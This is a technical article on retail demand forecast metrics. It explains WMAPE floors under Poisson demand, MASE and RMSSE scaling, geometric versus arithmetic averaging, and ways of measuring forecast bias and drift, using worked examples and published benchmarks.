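Some companies weight errors by price or cost instead of units. The best choice depends on who uses the forecast. For example, *Automobile demand forecasting* leaves out revenue weights because a car maker plans production by number of vehicles.

### When volume moves and forecasting doesn't

Suppose a promotion doubles item A's sales to 320 units and its errors double too, to 16 units. WMAPE stays at 5% for item A and 150% for the slow items, but the pooled WMAPE of the mean forecast falls from 18.2% to 11.9%. If item A's sales and errors halve instead, the pooled WMAPE rises to 29.2%. Both changes come from the mix of fast and slow sales, not from better or worse forecasting. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, warn that an alarm set at a fixed level, such as a WMAPE of 70%, will therefore sometimes go off without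 cause and sometimes miss a real problem.

WMAPE can also mislead when demand has a trend or seasonality. Rombouts and colleagues note that it assumes a stable mean, so they report MASE as a check. If a growing item sells 100 units a week one year and 200 the next, and the forecast misses by 20 units a week in both years, its WMAPE drops from 20% to 10%. For a seasonal item, WMAPE can fall and rise in this way every year.

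Some periods are also harder to forecast than others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a small version of Chronos-2 had a WMAPE of 7.9% in stable weeks and 55% during holidays in the categories most sensitive to them. The seasonal naive forecast scored 10.9% and 120% in the same tests. The model's WMAPE was thus 27% below the benchmark's in stable weeks and 54% below it during the holidays, so the model arguably helped most where its own score was worst. A WMAPE from one season is therefore a poor guide to another unless it is reported with a simple benchmark's score for the same weeks.

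### The best score anyone could get

Even a forecaster who knows an item's average demand exactly can't know how many customers will come on a given day. If demand follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean λ, a simple formula gives the lowest achievable WMAPE.

Take λ to be a whole number, so that the median of demand is also λ and no forecast has a lower expected absolute error. Write P(k) for the probability of selling k units. Demand averages λ, so the expected amounts above and below λ are equal, and the expected absolute error is twice the amount above:

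E|Y − λ| = 2 Σ (k − λ)P(k), summed over all k > λ

For a Poisson distribution kP(k) = λP(k − 1), so each term in the sum equals λ[P(k − 1) − P(k)]. Added together, these terms cancel except for the first, λP(λ). The expected absolute error is therefore 2λP(λ), and dividing by mean sales λ gives

lowest possible WMAPE = 2P(λ)

At a mean of 1 unit, the chance of selling exactly 1 is 0.368, so the floor is 74%. At a mean of 100 units, the chance of selling exactly 100 is 0.040, so the floor is 8%. For a large mean λ, the floor is close to 0.8/√λ, so an item has to sell four times as much for its floor to halve.

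| Mean sales per period | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible WMAPE | 100% | 74% | 54% | 35% | 25% | 13% | 8% |

When mean demand is 0.5, median demand is zero, so forecasting zero gives the lowest possible WMAPE, 100%. Forecasting the true mean would give a WMAPE of 121%.

A single WMAPE target for all items is therefore unfair. A target of 30% is impossible for any Poisson item that sells fewer than about seven units a period. For an item that sells 100, the same target is nearly four times the floor, so a planner could meet it with a poor forecast. The floor also accounts for part of the seasonal swing in WMAPE. An ice cream that sells 400 units a week in July and 25 in January has a floor of 4% in summer and 16% in winter.

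The Poisson model won't suit every item. Item A's 5% is below the 13% floor for 40 units a week because its made-up sales are steadier than real ones. The slow items sell in fours, so they are harder to forecast than Poisson demand, and their floor is 100% rather than 74%. Tichy and colleagues give the real example of bathroom tiles, which nobody buys for days until one customer buys enough for a whole room. The model fits supermarket sales better. At the British chain Sainsbury's, 87.5% of the items sold are bought singly.

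### Grading a forecast against its floor

Comparisons between departments are where the floor does most damage, and Tichy and colleagues demonstrate this on four weeks of M5 sales. They constructed an artificial forecast that is as good as Poisson demand allows and equally good in every department. Its scores still differ widely:

| Department | Mean daily sales per item and store | WMAPE | MAE |
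|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 37% | 0.90 |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 50% | 0.74 |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 77% | 0.24 |

A manager would send the data scientists to Hobbies based on WMAPE, or to Foods based on MAE, even though there is nothing to fix in either category.

Across all departments, this ideal forecast has a WMAPE of 45%. The best method in Gu and colleagues' tests reached about 63% on a full year of M5 data. Less than a third of that 63% is likely to be avoidable, and probably much less, because Tichy and colleagues inferred the average demand for each item and day from the same sales they used to score the forecast, and real forecasters don't have those sales in advance.

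Their correction begins by grouping forecasts of similar size into buckets, typically five for every tenfold increase. The grouping has to use the forecast rather than actual sales. A bucket of days with high sales would tend to contain days when demand happened to exceed the forecast, so even an ideal forecast would look too low there.

The method then compares each bucket's score with the Poisson value and with six grades, from "excellent" to "unacceptable", that correspond to demand more variable than Poisson. For a forecast of 10 units, a variance of 10 is perfect, 26 is "good" and 136 is "unacceptable". For a forecast of m units, the variance is m + f × m^1.5, with a fixed f for each grade, so "good" means a variance of about 1.5 at 1 unit and about 600 at 100 units. Each bucket is rated from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect), and the overall rating is the average over buckets, weighted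 by their number of observations. Bias gets a separate rating. The method works with WMAPE, but the authors prefer to base the ratings on a score for the whole distribution, partly because the forecast that minimises WMAPE jumps from 0 to 1 when mean demand passes 0.69.

The correction can reverse a ranking. A LightGBM model (a common machine-learning method based on decision trees) had a WMAPE of 57% in Foods 3 and 66% in Household 1, but its ratings were 65% and 76%, so it performed better in Household 1 despite the higher WMAPE. At Sainsbury's, fresh food did better than non-food items on both measures, with a WMAPE of 37% against 75% and a rating of 89% against 79%, though both ratings counted as "excellent".

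The grades call for some caution. The authors set the boundaries themselves, and they work for Blue Yonder, which produced the Sainsbury's forecasts and has filed patent applications on the method. Another vendor could choose different boundaries. The Poisson floor doesn't depend on those choices, and you can calculate it in a spreadsheet. A team that sorts its forecasts into buckets and puts 2P(λ) next to each bucket's WMAPE gets most of the benefit, at least for items that customers buy one at a time.

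## How do MASE and RMSSE scale errors, and how do they relate to percentages?

MASE and RMSSE divide a forecast's error on an item by the error that a naive forecast made on the same item in the past. If an item's sales vary a lot from week to week, the naive error is large, so a forecast can miss by more and still get the same score. Neither metric divides by sales, so periods with zero sales cause no trouble.

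Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because existing measures failed on ordinary data. They tested four simple forecasting methods on a series from an earlier forecasting competition, Walt Disney's monthly stock returns, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. Because of zeros and repeated values, MASE was the only measure they could use on all three series. RMSSE came later, with the M5 competition, when Makridakis and colleagues replaced MASE's absolute errors with squared ones because they wanted forecasts of average sales.

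### The two formulas

Suppose the training data are y₁ to yₙ and the test covers the next h periods. With F for the forecast and A for actual sales,

MASE = [Σ|F − A| / h] ÷ [Σ|yₜ − yₜ₋₁| / (n − 1)]

RMSSE = √( [Σ(F − A)² / h] ÷ [Σ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² / (n − 1)] )

The sums on the left run over the test periods. Those on the right add up the naive forecast's errors over the training periods, from the second onwards.

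The example store has nine training weeks, so each item has eight week-to-week changes. Item A's sales always changed by 4 units, which gives a naive MAE of 4 and a naive MSE of 16. Each slow item changed by 4 units four times and stayed at zero four times, which gives a naive MAE of 2 and a naive MSE of 8.

| Item | Forecast | MAE | MASE | MSE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.71 |
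| Each slow item | mean | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Each slow item | zero | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.71 |

MASE prefers the zero forecast and RMSSE the mean forecast, just as MAE and MSE do.

When sales have a season of m periods, forecasters often use the seasonal naive forecast in the denominator, replacing yₜ₋₁ with yₜ₋ₘ and n − 1 with n − m. For daily supermarket sales m is usually 7, so each day is compared with the same day a week earlier. The choice of denominator can change the score a good deal. If an item's sales change by an average of 6 units from one day to the next, but only 4 from one day to the same day the next week, a forecast with an MAE of 3 has a MASE of 0.5 with the plain denominator and 0.75 with the seasonal one. The M5 used the plain version on daily data. A MASE or RMSSE from another company means little unless the company states which denominator it used.

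### Converting between MASE and WMAPE

An item's MAE is its WMAPE multiplied by its mean demand in the test period. For a single series, therefore,

MASE = WMAPE × mean test demand ÷ naive training MAE

Two items can have the same MASE even when their WMAPEs differ by a factor of twenty. Item A has a WMAPE of 5%, mean demand of 40 and a naive MAE of 4, so its MASE is 0.05 × 40 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A slow-moving item with a forecast of zero has a WMAPE of 100%, mean demand of 1 and a naive MAE of 2, so its MASE is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

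WMAPE compares the error with the volume sold, while MASE compares it with the naive forecast's error, which reflects how difficult the item has been to forecast. The naive error was 10% of mean sales for item A and 200% for each slow item, and the forecast's error was half of that in both cases. The formula also converts MASE to WMAPE. If an item sells 50 units a week and has a naive MAE of 10, a MASE of 0.8 means an MAE of 8 and a WMAPE of 16%. But the conversion depends on the item, so a MASE of 0.8 has no fixed percentage equivalent.

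For a group of items, the conversion works only if the team pools the errors, dividing the group's total error by its total naive error. The mean forecast then scores 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 for the store and the zero forecast 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. This pooled score adds little because it ranks forecasts exactly as pooled WMAPE does. Teams usually average MASE over the items instead, which gives 0.70 and 0.50. A unit of error on a slow item counts twice as much as a unit on item A in this average, the same in pooled WMAPE, and forty times as much in a simple average of the items' WMAPEs. Averaged MASE is thus a compromise between pooled WMAPE, which hides slow items, and averaged WMAPE, which slow items dominate.

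RMSSE can't be calculated from WMAPE, because WMAPE doesn't depend on how the error is spread over the weeks. Item A's forecast is exactly right in two weeks and 4 units out in the other two. If it had been 2 units out every week, its WMAPE would still be 5%, but its RMSSE would fall from 0.71 to 0.50. Analysts who want a percentage based on squared error can divide the RMSE by mean sales, which gives 7% for item A.

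Like WMAPE, this percentage is unreliable when sales have a trend, a problem also described on R-bloggers. The naive error is steadier. For example, an item whose sales grow by 2 units every week has a naive MAE of 2 whether it sells 20 units or 200.

### A score below 1 doesn't prove that the forecast beat the naive one

Hyndman and Koehler explain that a MASE of 2 means the test errors were about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on the training data. A forecast can therefore have a MASE below 1 without beating a naive forecast in the test period. Item A sold 40 units in the last training week, so a naive forecast made at that point would predict 40 units for each of the four test weeks. Both forecasts in the example also predict 40 units each week, so the naive forecast would have the same MASE as they do, 0.5.

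The same is true of the zero forecast for items B, C and D, which sold nothing in the last training week. Item E sold 4 units that week, and a naive forecast of 4 units a week would have had a MASE of 1.5.

An RMSSE above 1 does not necessarily mean that a forecast is worse than the naive one, because the denominator measures errors one period ahead while most retail forecasts look further. Suppose daily sales followed a random walk, in which each day's sales equal the previous day's plus an independent random step. The naive forecast would then be the best available, but its MSE would grow in proportion to the number of days ahead. Over the M5's 28 days, the MSE would average 14.5 times the one-day figure, giving an RMSSE of √14.5, or about 3.8. Real sales vary much less than this, but in Makridakis and colleagues' chart of the M5 teams that beat the naive forecast, the weighted scores still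 extend well above 1.

### The best score for steady demand

WMAPE has a different floor for every sales volume. RMSSE has the same one for all items with steady demand. Suppose an item's sales vary independently around a constant mean, with variance σ², and a forecaster knows that mean exactly. The forecast's MSE is then σ². The naive forecast's error is the difference between two independent periods' sales, and the variance of that difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ². In the long run, therefore,

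RMSSE = √(σ² ÷ 2σ²) = √½ ≈ 0.71

The result doesn't depend on the volume or shape of the distribution, so a company can use 0.71 as a benchmark for both milk cartons and bathroom tiles, which it can't do with any single WMAPE. A score clearly below 0.71 suggests that demand has a pattern, such as a weekly cycle or a promotion calendar, that the forecast captures and the naive forecast misses. It can also mean that the test period was calmer than the training period. The slow items in the example store score 0.61 because their sales are regular. They never sell in two consecutive weeks, so the naive forecast does worse than it would if sales came at random.

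MASE has no such common floor. Suppose an item sells s units with probability p in each period, and otherwise nothing. The mean forecast is ps. It is s(1 − p) too low when there is a sale and ps too high when there isn't, so its MAE is

p × s(1 − p) + (1 − p) × ps = 2sp(1 − p)

The naive forecast is wrong only when exactly one of two consecutive periods has a sale. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the error is then s units, so the naive MAE is also 2sp(1 − p). A forecast equal to average demand therefore has a MASE of 1 for any p and s. The zero forecast has an MAE of sp and a MASE of 1 ÷ [2(1 − p)].

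| Chance of a sale per period | MASE, mean forecast | MASE, zero forecast | RMSSE, mean forecast | RMSSE, zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On MASE, a forecast of the true average demand scores no better than repeating last week's sales. A forecast of zero scores almost twice as well, which would be hard to explain to a buyer. On RMSSE, the mean forecast beats the zero forecast in every row, but its lead shrinks from 0.29 to 0.02 as sales become rarer. For the slowest items, a team needs a lot of test data to reliably distinguish a useful forecast from a forecast of zero using RMSSE.

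### When the denominator fails

If an item's history is constant, its naive error is zero and both metrics are undefined. A zero denominator is rare with the plain naive forecast but more likely with a seasonal one. In the example store, every item's training sales repeat exactly every four weeks, so with a four-week season, MASE would be undefined for all five items.

When an item's history is short, its denominator depends on chance. Many M5 products went on sale after the start of the data, so the organisers computed each denominator using only data from the first recorded sale onward. This is sensible, because years of zeros before a launch would otherwise shrink the naive error. But applying the rule to the example store leaves eight weeks of history for item B and six for item D. The mean forecast's RMSSE would be 0.66 for B and 0.56 for D, although both have the same sales pattern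 and the same forecast.

Old sales history can also distort the scaled error. Suppose that for half of item A's recorded past, frequent promotions made its sales change by 20 units from one week to the next, and the store has since stopped them. The naive MAE would be 12 instead of 4, and the same forecast would have a MASE of 0.17 instead of 0.50. An item that has grown from 4 units a week to 40 has the reverse problem, because its denominator still includes the small changes from its early weeks.

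Items with long runs of zeros distort an average the most. Suppose an item sold 4 units once, in the middle of 104 training weeks. Two of its 103 week-to-week changes are 4 units and the rest are zero, so its naive MAE is 0.08. If it sells 4 units in one week of a four-week test, a forecast of zero has an MAE of 1 and a MASE of about 13. Adding this item to a hundred others that average 0.70 raises the average to 0.82. The square root in RMSSE reduces the effect: the item scores 3.6 and the average rises to 0.73.

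Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn about such near-zero denominators and checked that none of the 100 tasks in their forecasting benchmark, *fev-bench*, had them. A retailer with thousands of slow-selling items will probably have some. It can set a minimum denominator, or leave out items with too few past sales and report how many it left out.

### Averaging ratios

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to averaging MASE across items with the arithmetic mean. Suppose a forecast halves the naive error on one item and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the forecast looks 25% worse than the naive one. Davydenko and Fildes argue that the gain and the loss are equal in proportion and should cancel. They do cancel in the geometric mean, because the square root of 0.5 × 2 is 1.

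When MASE is averaged arithmetically across items, the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. For example, if forecast A has an MAE of 1 on the first item and 4 on the second, forecast B has an MAE of 2 on both, and the naive MAE is 2 for both items, the average MASE is 1.25 for A and 1 for B. With a seasonal denominator of 1 for the first item and 4 for the second, the two scores swap. The geometric mean of MASE is the same for A and B under either denominator.

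Davydenko and Fildes therefore propose the average relative MAE, or AvgRelMAE. For each item, the analyst divides the forecast's MAE by a benchmark's MAE over the same test periods. With r for this ratio and n for the number of test forecasts for the item,

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ n ln r ÷ Σ n )

The formula averages the logarithms of the ratios, giving more weight to items with more forecasts, and converts the result back into a ratio. A value of 0.90 means the forecast's MAE is typically 10% below the benchmark's. In the example store, with the mean forecast as the benchmark, the zero forecast has a ratio of 1 for item A and 0.67 for each slow item, so its AvgRelMAE is 0.72. The zero forecast still scores better than the mean forecast because the geometric mean changes how the ratios are combined, but the ratios are still based on absolute errors.

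They tested the measure on 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Managers there had adjusted 69% of the software's monthly forecasts by hand. The results for the adjusted forecasts come from their later chapter, *Forecast Error Measures* (2016):

| Measure | All adjustments: software | All adjustments: managers | Upward adjustments: software | Upward adjustments: managers |
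|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% | 38.9% | 61.5% |
| WMAPE, averaged over items | 36% | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MAPE shows that the managers' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, while AvgRelMAE shows that they reduced the error by 10%. A company that relied on MAPE might have told the managers to stop adjusting. MASE also shows an improvement, of about 6%, and differs from AvgRelMAE mainly in showing no benefit from upward adjustments. The table is therefore strong evidence against MAPE but much weaker evidence against MASE.

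Davydenko and Fildes note that AvgRelMAE can be biased when each item has only a few test forecasts, though they find the effect usually negligible with more than five. With only one forecast per item, it favours methods that make many tiny errors and a few huge ones. In their example, two methods have the same MSE, but the more erratic one scores 0.69 against the other.

Slow items are a bigger problem. If an item sells nothing during the test, a forecast of zero has an MAE of 0, the logarithm of its ratio is minus infinity, and the AvgRelMAE for the whole range is 0, a perfect score. If an item has an independent one-in-four chance of a sale each week, 32% of four-week tests contain no sale. Using RMSE instead of MAE doesn't help, because it would also be 0. Davydenko and Fildes suggest dropping the highest and lowest 5% of values, but that isn't enough when a third of the range has a ratio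 of 0. Only 4% of the months in their data had no demand.

Recent work on intermittent demand supports the arithmetic mean. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compares ways of combining scores for forecasts of the whole distribution, using M5 data among others. When test sets are short, the scores are heavily skewed, and choosing by median score, average rank or share of wins can select the wrong model. The arithmetic mean of scaled scores avoids this, and all the criteria converge as the test sets get longer. The same reasoning counts against the geometric mean, which gives very large weight to a lucky run of zeros. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) defends MASE on other grounds, arguing that it suits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, unlike several other criteria.

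Davydenko and Fildes are right that an average MASE of 1 is a poor threshold for an acceptable forecast, but the arithmetic mean is safer for choosing between forecasts of slow-moving items. A team that wants to reward the mean forecast in short tests should average the squared ratios over items before taking the square root, because averaging the roots can again favour the zero forecast.

### How current benchmarks do it

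The large public benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models combine arithmetic and geometric means. In fev-bench, 20 of whose 96 datasets come from retail, Shchur and colleagues compute MASE with a seasonal naive denominator and take the arithmetic mean over the series in each task. They then divide each model's result by the seasonal naive forecast's result on the same task, and limit this ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task decides the outcome. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios over the 100 tasks, so a score of 30% means that errors are typically 30% below those of the seasonal naive forecast. A positive score does mean that the model beat the naive forecast on average, because both are evaluated on the same test data.

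GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce, has made a similar change. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally used a form of MAPE and a score for the whole distribution, both divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. A note on the leaderboard's code (*src/utils.py*) records a "change to MASE and geometric mean to aggregate results". The project page, Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, added a ranking by MASE in August 2025.

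Newer work follows the same pattern. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports its MASE skill score on fev-bench among 29 methods. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) calculates WAPE for each task, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios to a plain naive forecast's WAPE.

All of these point-forecast scores use absolute errors, and *WhatIf-Bench* scores each model's median forecast. A retailer that picks a model from such a leaderboard is therefore choosing one that forecasts medians well. For slow-selling items, the retailer should instead use the model's mean forecast, if it offers one, and score that forecast with RMSSE on the retailer's own data.

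### Theil's U2

Theil's U2 is an older statistic that resembles RMSSE. In its simplest form, it divides the forecast's RMSE by the RMSE of a one-step naive forecast over the same test period, whereas RMSSE takes its naive error from the training period. Many textbooks first divide every error by the previous period's sales, which makes U2 useless for items with zero sales in some periods.

This makes no difference for the slow items, because their naive MSE is 8 in both periods. Item A's sales were less steady in the test period, changing by 0, 4, 8 and 4 units from week to week, so its naive MSE was 24, compared with 16 in training. Its U2 is √(8 ÷ 24) = 0.58, while its RMSSE is 0.71.

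U2 adjusts for a difficult test period. If Christmas doubles both an item's weekly changes and the forecast's errors, RMSSE doubles and U2 stays the same. But U2's denominator is unreliable when the test is short. An item with a one-in-four chance of a sale each week has a naive error of zero in about 24% of four-week tests, and U2 is then undefined. Makridakis and colleagues chose RMSSE over relative measures for this reason. RMSSE's training-period denominator also stays fixed when a team compares several test periods, whereas U2's changes with each one.

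The name causes confusion too. Theil also proposed a statistic now called U1, which divides the RMSE by the sum of two terms: the root mean square of the forecasts and that of actual sales. U1 always lies between 0 and 1, so a value below 1 reveals nothing about the naive forecast. Jahin, Shahriar and Al Amin (2024), in *MCDFN*, report a Theil's U of 0.1181 for a neural network that forecasts demand, and conclude that it beats the naive forecast because the value is below 1. Their RMSE is 4.86, so if the statistic were U2, the naive forecast's RMSE would have to be about 41. Yet an MAE of 4.0 and a MAPE of 20% suggest average sales of roughly 20 units, which would make U1 about 0.12. The reported figure is therefore probably U1. (Theil's bias proportion, which splits the MSE into parts, is a different statistic again.)

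A team that uses RMSSE can get most of U2's benefit by also scoring a naive forecast made on the same date and for the same weeks as its own. Dividing the team's RMSSE by the naive forecast's RMSSE cancels the training-period denominator, so the ratio directly compares the two forecasts' errors on the test data. For item A the ratio is exactly 1 because the two forecasts are the same.

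## How should over- and under-forecasting be measured?

WMAPE, MASE and RMSSE measure how large the errors are, but a store that always orders too much can get the same score as one that always orders too little. Bias metrics keep the sign of each error, so random errors mostly cancel and a persistent tendency to over- or under-forecast remains. Bias is worth tracking separately because, as *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* explains, a forecaster can in principle avoid it, while some error is unavoidable since demand is partly random. Few companies seem to track it. In *What is forecast bias?*, Jain cites an Institute of Business Forecasting survey in which only 4.3% of companies calculated bias.

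### One name, several formulas

Forecasters use the name "mean forecast bias" for at least three calculations. With F for the forecast, A for actual sales and n for the number of forecasts, they are

mean error = Σ(F − A) / n

forecast-to-sales ratio = ΣF / ΣA

MFB = (ΣF − ΣA) / ΣA

The mean error is in units, so a planner can't use it to compare a fast seller with a slow one. The ratio and MFB are percentages, and MFB is the ratio minus 100%. In the example store, the mean forecast has an MFB of 0. The zero forecast is 16 units short of the 176 sold, so its MFB is −16/176, or −9.1%.

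The sign is a bigger source of confusion than the formula. Infor's *Mean Forecast Error*, a page of documentation for planning software, subtracts the forecast from demand. RELEX's *Measuring forecast accuracy*, a guide from a retail software vendor, uses the ratio. Angam, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization*, applied the MFB formula to vaccine sales at the drug maker GSK, and *Automobile demand forecasting* has the same formula with the opposite sign. The zero forecast would therefore get four different scores:

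| Source | Calculation | Zero forecast's score |
|---|---|---|
| Infor | average of demand minus forecast | +0.8 units per item and week |
| RELEX | forecast ÷ sales | 90.9% |
| Angam and colleagues | (forecast − actual) ÷ actual | −9.1% |
| *Automobile demand forecasting* | (actual − forecast) ÷ actual | +9.1% |

Forecasters are unlikely to agree on whether error should be actual minus forecast or forecast minus actual. Green and Tashman (2009) report that the forecasters they asked made good arguments for both. A team can avoid the problem by writing "9% too low" on its dashboard instead of a signed number.

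*Error measures* notes that some forecasters divide by the forecast instead of actual sales. This changes the zero forecast's bias only slightly for the whole store, from −9.1% to −10%, but for the slow items alone it requires dividing by zero.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the team notices that the zero forecast is 9.1% too low and raises every forecast by 10%. Item A's forecast goes up from 40 to 44 units a week, and the slow items stay at 0. The new forecast totals 176 units, so its MFB is 0. But it is 10% too high for item A and 100% too low for each of the other four items, and the 16 extra units of item A can't meet demand for those items.

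RELEX also warns that large errors on single products can cancel in the group total and make the forecast look accurate. Angam and colleagues prevent this by averaging the absolute values of the items' biases, weighted by sales volume. For the topped-up forecast, item A contributes 16 units of bias and the slow items another 16, for a total of 32 units out of 176, or 18.2%.

| Forecast | MFB | Weighted absolute bias | WMAPE |
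|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Zero | −9.1% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Topped-up | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The weighted absolute bias is the only one of the three metrics that separates the mean forecast from the topped-up one. It can never exceed WMAPE, because errors on the same item can still cancel between weeks. When the two are equal, as they are for the topped-up forecast, no item has errors in both directions. (Theil's bias proportion makes a similar comparison with squared errors.)

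A "weighted" bias metric doesn't necessarily have this protection. If a team weights each item's bias by its sales but keeps the signs, the item's sales cancel and the result is the ordinary MFB again. More's "weighted bias" for Amazon devices works this way, and so does the formula that Angam and colleagues printed, which leaves out the absolute-value bars their text describes. The printed formula would score the topped-up forecast at 0.

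More's "WMAPE" is really a weighted absolute bias. It compares each item's total forecast with its total sales over the whole horizon, so daily over- and under-forecasts cancel out before it takes the absolute value. This helps explain why correcting the bias of Amazon's forecasts improved the score so much.

Absolute bias also has a weakness, because chance errors never cancel between items. Suppose again that each slow item had an independent one-in-four chance of selling 4 units in any week. A forecast of 1 unit a week would be right on average, but its four-week total would miss by an average of 2.5 units, or 63% of expected sales. Over a year, the average miss would still be 19% of expected sales. A high weighted absolute bias on slow items is therefore weak evidence of real bias unless the test is long.

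Errors also cancel over time, and whether they should depends on the product. Angam and colleagues measure bias over six months because a forecast that is too high one month can make up for one that is too low in another. That is reasonable for stock that keeps, but surplus strawberries from last week can't cover a shortage this week. A sensible window is about as long as unsold stock remains saleable.

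### Averaging percentages gives the wrong answer

Mean percentage error (MPE) is an older bias measure that divides each period's error by that period's sales and then averages the results. It can show bias in a forecast that is right on average. If an item sells 50 units one week and 150 the next, a forecast of 100 for each week has percentage errors of +100% and −33%, so its MPE is +33%. As with MAPE, the week with lower sales counts for more.

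Davydenko and Goodwin measured the effect with simulated sales whose true bias they knew. They generated 1,000 series of 36 values from their lognormal distribution and scored several constant forecasts. With their signs converted, so that positive means too high, four of the results are:

| Forecast | True bias | MPE |
|---|---|---|
| 198.2 (mean plus 30) | +18% | +51% |
| 168.2 (mean) | 0% | +28% |
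| 148.4 (median) | −12% | +13% |
| 138.2 (mean minus 30) | −18% | +5.5% |

MPE indicates a large over-forecast for the unbiased forecast, and it also indicates over-forecasting for both forecasts that are too low. A planner who relied on it would lower forecasts that already cause stockouts.

For a constant forecast F, the expected MPE is F × E(1/Y) − 1, where Y is demand. If demand is lognormal, E(1/Y) is exp(−μ + σ²/2), so a forecast of mean demand has an expected MPE of exp(σ²) − 1. With σ² = 0.25, this distortion is 28%, and the forecast with an expected MPE of zero is 131 units, 22% below mean demand.

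Symmetric demand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a second set of 1,000 series, Davydenko and Goodwin drew sales from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The MPE was +4.7% for the unbiased forecast, +25.6% for a forecast 20% too high, and −16.3% for one 20% too low.

Dividing by the naive forecast's error instead of sales avoids small divisors. Some researchers therefore divide each series' mean error by its naive MAE, take the absolute value and average over the series. On the normal data, this averaged absolute scaled bias was 0.90 for the forecasts that were one unit too high or too low, close to the true 0.88. But it was 0.12 for the unbiased forecast, because the average of 36 random errors is almost never zero, and taking absolute values stops positive and negative averages from cancelling across series. Four times as many test periods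 would halve the 0.12.

Davydenko and Goodwin's replacement takes each series' ratio of forecast to sales over the whole test and combines the ratios with a geometric mean. In the lognormal simulation, it gave 0% for the unbiased forecast and was within half a percentage point of the true bias for the others in the table. It works less well in a store with slow-selling items. The zero forecast has a ratio of 0 for items B to E, so the geometric mean is 0 and the reported bias for the whole store is −100%. The measure can also hide opposite biases, since forecasting double one item's sales and half another's gives 0%.

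### Too high on average, or too high most of the time?

All the measures so far are meant to capture mean bias, whether the forecast is too high or too low on average. Davydenko and Goodwin distinguish this from median bias, which a forecast has when over-forecasts and under-forecasts are not equally likely. When demand is skewed, no forecast can avoid both. In their lognormal data, a forecast of the mean has no mean bias but is too high in about 60% of periods. (Their results table shows 40%, the share of periods when it is too low.) A forecast of the median is too high in exactly half the periods but falls 12% short in total.

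The simplest measure of median bias is the percentage of periods in which the forecast was too high. This is misleading when many forecasts are exactly right, as on slow-selling items, so Davydenko and Goodwin add half the percentage of exact forecasts. A corrected figure of 50% indicates no median bias. In the example store, the corrected figure is 70% for the mean forecast, 40% for the zero forecast and 47.5% for the topped-up forecast, which comes closest to 50% despite having the worst item biases.

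The correction only partly solves the problem with zeros. For the slow items, the zero forecast is the median of demand and should count as free of median bias, yet its corrected figure is 37.5%. The forecast is exactly right in twelve of the sixteen item-weeks, too low in four and never too high, so counting each exact hit as half gives six out of sixteen. The measure suits fast sellers, where exact hits are rare.

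It does have an easy significance test. If a forecast has no median bias and its errors are independent, each error is as likely to be positive as negative. The chance that nine or more out of ten errors have the same sign is then about 2%, so a team that sees this has good reason to look for a cause. *Nonparametric Tests for Bias in Estimates and Forecasts*, from the US Census Bureau, uses a form of this sign test for median bias. The paper's test for mean bias is based on the mean percentage error, so it is a poor choice for skewed sales.

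Davydenko and Goodwin recommend measuring median bias for forecasts that minimise absolute error and mean bias for those that minimise squared error. They criticise studies that report mean bias next to an absolute-error metric. Their approach makes sense for judging whether a method has done what it was trained to do, but mean bias still matters to a retailer because the total number of units it orders depends on the mean. If a team selects forecasts by WMAPE, it needs the warning that an MFB of −9.1% provides, even if the forecast is a perfect median.

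### Detecting drift

A forecast can be unbiased for years and then fall behind when demand changes. The tracking signal is a running check for this. It divides the sum of the errors so far by their MAE:

tracking signal = Σ(F − A) / MAE

*Error measures* gives the usual rule of thumb that a signal consistently outside ±4 is evidence of bias. Suppose item A's weekly sales start alternating between 42 and 46 while its forecast stays at 40. After five weeks, the errors are −2, −6, −2, −6 and −2. Their sum is −18 and the MAE is 3.6, so the signal is −5. As long as every error has the same sign, the signal's size equals the number of weeks, so it passes the limit in the fifth week.

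If nobody restarts the sum, however, the limit of 4 produces many false alarms. The sum of random errors tends to drift from zero roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of weeks. With independent, normally distributed errors and no bias, the signal would be outside ±4 about 31% of the time after ten weeks and about 66% of the time after a year. A team can restart the sum at regular intervals or widen the limits as the number of weeks grows.

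D. W. Trigg's 1964 version solves this by giving errors less weight as they age. It keeps two running averages, one of the errors and one of their absolute values. Each week, the new error or its absolute value gets 10% of the weight, and the old average gets 90%. The signal is the first average divided by the second, so it lies between −1 and +1. With these weights, a value beyond 0.51 in either direction suggests bias. If the errors had been balanced and then all became equally large in one direction, the signal would pass that limit after seven weeks.

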